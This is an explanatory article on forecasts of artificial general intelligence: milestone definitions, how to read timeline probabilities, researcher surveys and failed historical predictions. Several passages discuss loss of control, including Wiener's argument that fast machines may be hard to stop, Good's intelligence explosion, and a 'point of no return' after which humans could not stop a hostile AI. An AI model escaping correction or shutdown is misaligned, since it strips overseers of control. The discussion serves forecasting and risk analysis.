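# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence within a decade, and the dispute over freedom from work and loss of control

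## What is being forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that could do most intellectual work at human level. Researchers use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when AGI, or a related milestone, will arrive. Many heads of AI companies and some independent forecasters have timelines of ten years or less, while other experts expect it to take decades longer. Those who think AGI is near disagree about what will follow. Some foresee machines producing so much, so cheaply, that nobody needs a job, others foresee people losing control of the machines, and quite a few think either could happen.

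Dates alone are hard to compare, as two forecasts from 2026 show. In September Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, was still "comfortable" with giving "minimal AGI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. A few months earlier a panel of AI experts had given 2050 as its median year for AGI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). (A superforecaster is a person with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions.)

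The two dates are for different kinds of system. Legg said on Google DeepMind: The Podcast that he calls a system minimal AGI once it can do the mental tasks that ordinary people can usually do. The panel's AGI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A machine that could plan a holiday, follow an argument and learn a card game as well as an ordinary adult would count towards Legg's milestone, even if it were far worse at tax law than a good tax lawyer.

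Definitions don't explain the whole gap. Legg also forecasts "full AGI", which covers the entire range of human thought, up to new scientific theories and symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). Full AGI would be at least as capable as the system in the panel's forecast, yet his timeline puts it in the early or mid-2030s, about fifteen years before the panel's median. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that differing definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement across the field, but that a substantial part remains when people use the same definition and look at the same data.

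### The milestones, from least to most demanding

The order below is rough, because some milestones ask for breadth and others for depth.

| Milestone | What a system must be able to do | Includes physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Pass four fixed tests of language, mathematics and game-playing | No |
| AGI | Do most intellectual work at human level | Usually not |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Do the job of the best human AI researcher, faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies | No |
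| Powerful AI | Outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work alone for days or weeks | Only by directing machines remotely |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided | Yes |
| Full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes |

"Weakly general AI" comes from Metaculus, a website that collects probability forecasts from the public and combines them. To qualify, a single system has to pass for human in a typed conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, score well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn an old Atari game. A system could do all of this without being able to hold down a job. Metaculus also runs a harder question on AGI, with four conditions that include handling physical objects. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI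 timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers charity, criticises that definition as both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so the robot condition could delay the date until long after software can do remote work. But the conditions don't cover long projects or original scientific insight, so a system could satisfy all four and still fail at most remote jobs.

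AGI is the loosest of these terms. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, takes it to mean AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, while Sarma and colleagues refer to most economically valuable work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, requires AI to match the top human experts across virtually all cognitive tasks. Because the definitions vary so much, some people can claim that AGI is already here. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had done so by September 2026, but Legg thought the claim premature, according to CNA. Under his test, a system would first have to manage all the typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings would then have to search for months without finding a weak point.

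A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is narrower than AGI because it needs to be good at only one occupation, but it has to beat the best people in that occupation. The wording in the table follows AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario. By November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) was describing SAR as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. AI research gets its own milestone because automating it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones, with people doing less and less of the work. If that process made AI abilities grow very fast, the result would be an intelligence explosion. Its expected product is superintelligence, which *Takeoff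 Forecast* defines as AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he described a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, finish tasks of days or weeks on its own, and run as millions of copies at many times human speed. He summed it up as a country of geniuses in a datacentre. The system would have no body, but it could operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer.

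HLMI and full automation of labour both come from surveys of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers' median years were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But for both milestones, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible and leave adoption aside. Language models did most of the drafting of the RAND review, under human direction and checking, which is a reason to check such details against the original survey. 80,000 Hours offers two other guesses. Respondents may picture people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, whatever machines can do, or they may not have thought very hard about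 the questions.

Nobody can measure the distance to these milestones directly, so forecasters use proxies. The most common is the time horizon, devised by the research organisation METR. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with an 80% time horizon of three hours succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

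### How to read a timeline

A careful timeline is a set of probabilities by year. The following figures are invented to illustrate the view of a forecaster who thinks AGI could well come soon but allows for long delays.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7% | 7% |
| 2028 | 11% | 18% |
| 2029 | 9% | 27% |
| 2030 | 7% | 34% |
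| 2031 | 6% | 40% |
| 2032 | 5% | 45% |
| 2033 | 5% | 50% |
| 2034–2040 | 20% | 70% |
| 2041–2060 | 18% | 88% |
| After 2060, or never | 12% | |

The most likely single year for AGI to arrive (the mode) is 2028. The median year, by which the chance reaches 50%, is 2033. The median is later because AGI cannot arrive before now but could arrive very late, which gives the distribution a long right tail. The forecaster gives an 89% chance that AGI will arrive in some year other than 2028 or never, but someone who hears "2028" may take it for a confident prediction.

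A median can also move later as years pass without AGI. Suppose 2028 ends without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The 18 points on 2027 and 2028 no longer count, and the new median is the year by which half of the remaining 82 points have accumulated, about 2037. That is four years later than before, even though the forecaster has kept the same relative odds for every later year.

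Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so the probability takes seven years to rise from 25% to 50% and another eleven to reach 75%.

Confusing the mode with the median has led to misleading news reports. The AI Futures Project set its scenario *AI 2027* in the year its authors then considered most likely. When they published new estimates months later, several newspapers compared that old mode with the output of a new model run on median settings, and reported that the forecast had moved much later. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives comparable figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's best-known forecaster, had a median for AGI of 2028 when the scenario came out in April 2025. By January 2026 his median had moved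 about two and a half years later, to December 2030. The record of his forecasts also combines answers to different questions. His November 2020 entry concerns a "point of no return", and his November 2023 entry concerns the year when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs.

Many forecasts hold only under a condition. The expert panel's 2050 is one of them. The Institute first asked how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. The year 2050 is the median date supposing that this happens. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 with no condition attached, and since the panel put 75% of its conditional probability before 2065, the unconditional chance passes even odds somewhere between those years. (The sum is approximate, because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly.)

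Some forecasts also depend on what people do in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies held development back, a later arrival would not show that the forecast was wrong.

### When the system exists and when it does the work

Even after a technology works, it spreads into ordinary use gradually, a process economists call diffusion. Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. Adding ten years to his median date of 2034 for AGI roughly places the large change in office work in the 2040s.

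Alexander starts from the personal computer, which took about twenty years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most jobs. He thinks AI has spread faster so far. The gap could shrink because a capable enough AI could handle its own adoption, including the technical support and staff training that make firms hesitate over new software. Regulation could lengthen the gap, and it accounts for nearly all of the probability Alexander gives to a gap of more than ten years.

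Alexander's median forecast is that it will take four years to get from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. That is shorter than his median for diffusion, so in most of the futures he imagines, AI surpasses the best human minds while people still do most of the office work.

### Two outcomes, and why the date does not settle them

Abundance is the outcome in which AI makes goods and services so cheap that paid work becomes optional. Loss of control is the outcome in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems, whether this happens suddenly or gradually. Much of the dispute over these outcomes is about alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers and users intend. Both outcomes can occur together, since people might live in comfort under systems that nobody can switch off. It is also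 possible that neither occurs, if AI turns out to be just another useful technology.

A forecast of when machines *could* take over is also different from a forecast that they will. Alexander's "point of no return" is the moment after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. He gives even odds that it comes within ten years of AGI. This estimate does not cover whether any AI would want to eliminate humanity.

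People hold every combination of views about when AGI will arrive and how it will turn out. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects it soon and hopes for good from it. In October 2026 he predicted that it would arrive in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In interviews the year before, he had described the world after AGI, if all goes well, as one of "radical abundance". He also signed a public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

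Kokotajlo's dates are just as early, but he expects far worse outcomes. In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 he and five co-authors called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power across more firms and countries.

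Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research group Google Brain, is a fair example of someone who expects AGI to arrive late and turn out well. He has for years put AGI decades away while promoting AI as a general benefit on the scale of electricity, and in 2015 he compared the fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put their median date for AGI more than twenty years away, and 57.5% of them expect AI to have a positive effect. But that question covered only the United States over the next twenty years, so their optimism may not extend to the world after AGI.

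In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, warned that people could lose control of superintelligent machines. He gave a timeline of about eighty years, which he called more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. He was still alarmed, and argued that if astronomers found an asteroid due to strike the Earth in fifty years, nobody would say it was too soon to start work.

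When AGI will arrive and how well it will go are separate questions, but the answer to one can affect the answer to the other. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says it is realistic, though unlikely, that humanity loses control over its future during 2027, and that he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it that year. He thinks an early date makes a bad outcome more likely because alignment researchers would have less time to finish their work. This reason to fear an early date doesn't apply for someone who expects alignment to be easy.

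## 1930 to 2005: early predictions of leisure and of machines in charge

The expectation that machines would free people from work is older than the electronic computer. At the start of the Great Depression, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, asked how people in the richer countries might live a hundred years later. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, highlights two of his predictions, a rapid rise in productivity and a fall in the working week to fifteen hours. Productivity has so far risen as Keynes predicted, but the working week has not fallen to fifteen hours.

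Keynes based his growth forecast on compound interest rather than thinking machines. He expected the standard of living in "progressive countries" to be four to eight times as high by 2030, or growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. He thought capital might grow by 2% a year and that technical efficiency was already improving by more than 1% a year. He attributed part of the unemployment around him to people finding ways to save labour faster than they could find new uses for it. He called this "technological unemployment" and expected it to pass.

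Keynes's optimistic forecast depended on conditions, including no important wars and no important increase in population. Another world war followed, and the world's population roughly quadrupled, but output per head in Britain and the United States still rose into the range he had predicted.

Keynes's fifteen-hour week depended on a claim about what people want. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative ones, which people feel only because satisfying them puts them above their neighbours. He thought people might soon satisfy the absolute needs and turn to other things. But he feared that people bred to strive would break down when they no longer had to, so he suggested fifteen-hour weeks as a way to share the remaining work among everybody. The figure was not his estimate of how much labour the economy would require.

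Keynes was right that richer societies could work less, but a full-time job in Britain or the United States still takes more than twice the fifteen hours a week he predicted. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. Workers whose pay has barely risen can't easily afford more leisure. That is probably only part of the explanation, since many highly paid people work long hours too. Keynes himself gave another part when he conceded that relative needs may be insatiable.

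### Three arguments that machines might take charge

The mathematician Alan Turing discussed thinking machines in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He expected intellectuals to oppose such machines for fear of losing their jobs. He also thought that once machines had started to think, they would soon outstrip people, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, but he said little about how this would happen.

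In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) explained how people could lose control of machines. Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He started from an existing program that learned to play checkers (draughts). After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener took this as disproof of the comforting idea that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put in.

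Wiener then argued that even if people can understand everything a machine does, they may need longer to understand it than the machine needs to do it. They might then have the power to switch it off but not know in time that they should. He added that machines follow their instructions literally. If somebody programs a bottle factory for maximum production, the owner may go bankrupt with a warehouse full of bottles that nobody will buy. A machine that learned strategy from a war game could win on points while its own country was destroyed. He therefore argued that people who can't interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

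This argument requires the machine's actions to be fast and hard to reverse, as Wiener said, but the machine need not be cleverer than people or want power. An owner who checks the warehouse once a week will see the surplus bottles and stop production.

Wiener also thought that a slave could not be both completely intelligent and completely obedient, though people want both. He expected this problem to get worse as machines improved.

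The British statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, supplied the argument that later writers on AI have used most. It has five steps:

1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
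4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. People would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it.

The first three steps are nearly true by definition. The fourth is weaker, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Suppose the first machine takes a year to design a successor that works twice as fast. If the next design is no harder, it takes six months, the one after takes three, and the whole infinite series takes two years. If each design takes twice as much work as the one before, the extra speed cancels the extra difficulty and every generation takes a year, which would still make the machines about a thousand times faster in a decade. If each design takes three times as much work, each generation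 takes longer than the last. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no argument about how fast the difficulty would grow.

Good considered both of the outcomes that people now argue about. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and a few pages later he raises the possibility that the human race will become redundant. An economist had estimated that Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", but he wasn't certain whether that value would be positive or negative.

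### Dated predictions that failed

Wiener refused to give dates. His friends in the field told him that a machine would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, and he reported this without endorsing it. They were right, as chess computers reached master level in the early 1980s. Other pioneers were bolder. Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of their predictions and read them in context for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Most of the predictions below come from his collection.

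| Made in | Forecaster | Prediction | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | Machines fool 30% of judges in a five-minute typed conversation | About 2000 |
| 1957 | Simon | A computer is the world chess champion | 1967 |
| 1959 | Good | A really useful artificial brain, if anyone builds one within a century | About 1972 to 1989 |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines can do any work that a man can do | 1980 |
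| 1962 | Good | Machines take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | People have largely solved the problem of creating AI | Within a generation |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 |

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Writers usually date this prediction, his best known, to a book he published in 1965, but Muehlhauser dates it to 1960. Simon thought that machines would be technically capable of everything but that people would still have jobs because of comparative advantage. Under comparative advantage, each side does the work at which it is relatively best, even if machines are better at all of it. He expected people to keep doing rough manual work, driving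 earth-moving equipment, solving some open-ended problems and providing face-to-face services, and this list has held up much better than his twenty-year forecast.

Simon was extrapolating from the first successes. By 1957 he was saying that machines could already think, learn and create, and that the range of problems they could handle would grow rapidly. Muehlhauser quotes historians of the period who say that Simon's colleagues also commonly assumed that whoever mastered chess would have found the core of human intelligence, and that working out how people think would take only a few years. The early methods worked on small, carefully simplified problems, but researchers could not make them work on larger ones. A computer did beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's date, but it could do little else.

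The most extreme prediction of the period may have been fabricated. In November 1970 *Life* magazine published Brad Darrach's article about Shakey, a wheeled robot built in California. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as saying that within three to eight years there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. He also quoted Minsky as saying that within months of that, the machine's powers would be "incalculable". Minsky denied saying this, wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 called the quotation made up.

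Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe Minsky's denial. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Turing "Ronald" and wrote that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Still, Minsky was not a cautious forecaster. Nobody disputes that in 1967 he wrote that he was convinced few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines within a generation. Like Simon, he was reasoning from programs that could play games, do some abstract mathematics and handle a little ordinary language.

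Good had no program to extrapolate from, so he based his estimate on the number of neurons in the brain and a guess at what artificial ones would cost. At ten dollars a neuron, he thought, a hundred billion dollars might pay for a simulation of a whole man. He also reasoned that building a machine as intelligent as a small lizard would be most of the achievement, because evolution had taken a relatively short time to get from simpler animals to people. Neither argument included a method for connecting the neurons or building a machine with a lizard's intelligence. His description of the machine has proved more accurate than his dates. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn by reinforcement and be good at language.

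AI researchers also disagreed more than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI were asked when machines would show adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. After about 1973, few experts still talked about human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mainly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial jobs such as checking computer orders.

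### Extrapolating computing power

Forecasts of early dates returned in the 1990s with a new argument. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993 that within thirty years people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good and called it the Singularity, the point beyond which he thought the old ways of predicting the future would stop working. He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The thirty years ended in 2023, but Vinge had also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and 2030 has not yet passed.

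Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing power a machine would need to match the human brain. He started with the computing needed to match the image processing in the human retina, then scaled this up to the size of the whole brain. In his 1988 book *Mind Children* he arrived at about ten trillion operations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that figure before 2010 and a thousand-dollar personal computer to reach it by 2030. A decade later he raised the requirement tenfold and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

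The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the same sort of curve back to about 1900, following the price of computation through transistors, vacuum tubes and mechanical calculators. He argued that the exponential growth in computation per dollar was itself speeding up. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he expected a computer to pass Turing's test by 2029. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he set the Singularity in 2045, when he expected the machine intelligence created in a single year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote.

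Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call this kind of argument "Moore's law hence AI", after the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years. They separate "grind", progress that comes from enough money and labour, from insight, which is much harder to predict. Extrapolating from hardware gives a date for AI only if the remaining work is grind, and they found that forecasters often left out the argument that it is. A Japanese supercomputer passed Moravec's original figure in 2002, but nobody had a program with human-level intelligence to run on it. Still, the extrapolators were right that computing power would matter a great deal, since later progress in neural networks came partly from using far more of it. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 looked eccentric for years, but it is now one of the dates Hassabis gives for AGI.

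Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, read these forecasts and was horrified. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in *Wired* in April 2000, he accepted that by about 2030 computers could be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of the time. Kurzweil looked forward to people merging with their machines. Moravec, who regarded robots as humanity's children, thought people would live for a while in comfortable retirement, supported by robot industries, before the robots displaced them, which Joy saw as a description of human extinction.

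Joy was most afraid of things that can copy themselves: robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines. Unlike a bomb, they can keep spreading after their makers have lost control of them. He also reprinted a passage from Kurzweil's book about people who gradually come to depend on machines until switching them off would be suicide. He was shaken to learn that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Joy wanted scientists to give up some lines of research altogether. He based his timetable on the same hardware curves, so it has the same gap, but the worry about gradual dependence would hold at any date.

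### How the forecasts did as a group

Armstrong and Sotala wanted to know whether these predictions had any pattern. They used a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, compiled by researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster had given a range.

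They tested two jokes about the field. The first is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from their own deaths. They rejected it because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that AI is always about twenty years away, which is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important and too far off to embarrass them during their career. The predictions fit this joke better: 21 of the 62 they classed as expert and 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts were no better than anybody else at predicting when AI would arrive.

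The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. The two had apparently misread a column that recorded *how* each person had reached a prediction, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that somebody had relied on expert intuition without giving further reasons. Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Grace's group, AI Impacts, had already sorted the forecasters by occupation, and Armstrong worked out how far ahead the predictions in each category fell:

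| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups no longer look alike. People who worked on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did. They may have known more about it or chosen the work because they were already optimists, and the figures can't show which. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away remains in every group except the last.

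The collection also included duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's opinion, and predictions that weren't about general AI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how the group cut the 95 predictions to 65, mainly by removing these entries. Muehlhauser points out that about 70% of the forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people questioned by one interviewer in 2011 and 2012. Many of the predictions are therefore not independent, so their agreement on roughly twenty years is weaker evidence of a universal bias than it first appears.

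In the cleaned data, all six predictions from before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. That would happen by luck only about 1.6% of the time, so the pioneers probably were unusually optimistic, and their failures are a poor guide to how later forecasters will do. Later predictions have a milder bias, because people who expect a startling date are more likely to announce it. AI Impacts (2015) estimated very roughly that the dates for human-level AI in public statements are up to a decade earlier than those similar people give in surveys.

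## Surveys of AI researchers since 2012

Surveys also reach researchers who would never announce a date for artificial general intelligence. Several teams have asked researchers similar questions since 2012, making it possible to track how opinion has changed.

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an influential early survey in 2012 and 2013, published in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to 549 people, of whom 170 replied: participants in two conferences, one on the theory of AI and one on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most-cited authors in the field. The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), defined as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median estimates were a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

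People often quote this result as "2040 to 2050" because the four groups gave different medians. The median was 2040 among respondents from the AGI conference, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and 2048 or 2050 in the other three groups. As in Armstrong's corrected figures, people who worked on AGI expected it sooner than their colleagues did.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has since led four surveys of researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or, from 2023, in a leading journal. Her group kept the name HLMI but extended the requirement from most human professions to every task. Respondents could ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

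| Answers collected | Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median year, HLMI | Median year, full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 31% | 2040 (lower bar) | Not asked |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

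*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the details of the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts published the fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, only in September 2026. A Hungarian press report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), describes its methods. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, then removed people it had invited by mistake.

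The forecast date for HLMI moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. It then moved thirteen years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and another five before the end of 2024. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the added venues held similar opinions, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the thirteen-year change. The forecast wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024, so the old joke that AI is always twenty years away doesn't fit these surveys.

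The forecasts moved in different directions. The researchers' date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later before it moved earlier. Respondents in 2023 gave later dates than the 2016 group for 15 of the 18 narrower tasks that AI Impacts had asked about in 2016. They also gave later dates for machines replacing truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, but an earlier date for machines replacing AI researchers.

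A small survey from October 2026 is more recent than the December 2024 answers, but it used a different definition of AGI and can't extend the series. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, gives the results. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% thought it already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and 19% expected it in three to five. But 52% also said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore have said both that a breakthrough was needed and that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so they either expect the breakthrough very soon or had not compared their two answers.

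### From many answers to one year

AI Impacts does not ask each researcher for a full set of probabilities by year. Each person gives three points, for example a 10% chance within 8 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 60. The analysts turn them into a combined forecast as follows:

1. They fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points. This is a curve that starts at zero today, rises to a single peak (or falls from the start) and has a long right tail.
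2. From each fitted curve, they read the chance that the person gives to HLMI by any particular year.
3. They average those chances across all respondents, year by year.
4. They report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

That year can differ from the typical respondent's own median. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 90%, 40% and 20%. The average is 50%, so the combined median is 2045, even though two of the three think HLMI will probably take longer.

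The choice of curve matters most for late dates. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass exactly through three points. Its cumulative probability also approaches 100%, which excludes the possibility that the event never happens. If a researcher gives full automation less than a 50% chance by the last year in the question, the fitted median falls after that year, where the researcher gave no answer. Some of the very late dates for full automation therefore come partly from the shape of the curve.

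The combined forecast also does not show how much researchers disagree. The margin of error around the average narrowed between 2022 and 2023, but Grace and colleagues explain that this was because more people answered, not because individual forecasts had converged. The headline year is only the middle of a wide range. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. AI Impacts' reanalysis of the data, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends quoting a range instead of a median. It treats tasks and occupations together and gives a 20% chance that full automation becomes feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

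### How the question changes the date

AI Impacts splits its respondents at random to see how much the wording matters. Half estimate how many years it will take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half estimate the probability at fixed times, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. If researchers had settled forecasts, both versions would produce about the same curve.

In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years had a median forecast of 17 years until HLMI, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities had a median of 34. The published forecast of 2047, then 24 years away, combines the two. Giving respondents fixed years had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues point out that even the 34-year figure was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, which is good evidence that opinion shifted.

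The gap between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labour is larger still. In the 2023 survey, the medians were 69 years apart, with 1,714 people answering the HLMI question and 774 the question on full automation. Both questions excluded adoption, so delays in adoption probably don't explain the gap.

The questions were presented differently. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question on full automation, respondents estimated when four occupations would be automated, then named a job they thought would be among the last. People who have just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than people who have considered "every task" in the abstract, but this is a guess. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap, and according to Portfolio,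 the report on the 2024 survey still calls it unclear.

A gap this large suggests that many AI researchers don't already have a date in mind, and are probably working out an answer on the spot from whatever the question makes vivid. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024, always in the same direction, so a bigger sample wouldn't remove it. Anyone who quotes 2047 as the field's forecast could have quoted 2116 from the same 2023 survey. Changes between surveys with identical wording are better evidence than the dates themselves, and since 2022 both dates have become earlier by years or decades.

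Grace and colleagues also made an indirect estimate. They asked respondents what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then assumed progress would continue at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, close to the direct answers for HLMI and far below the 93 years for full automation. But each projection covers only one area of research, and human-level performance in one area is less demanding than either HLMI or full automation.

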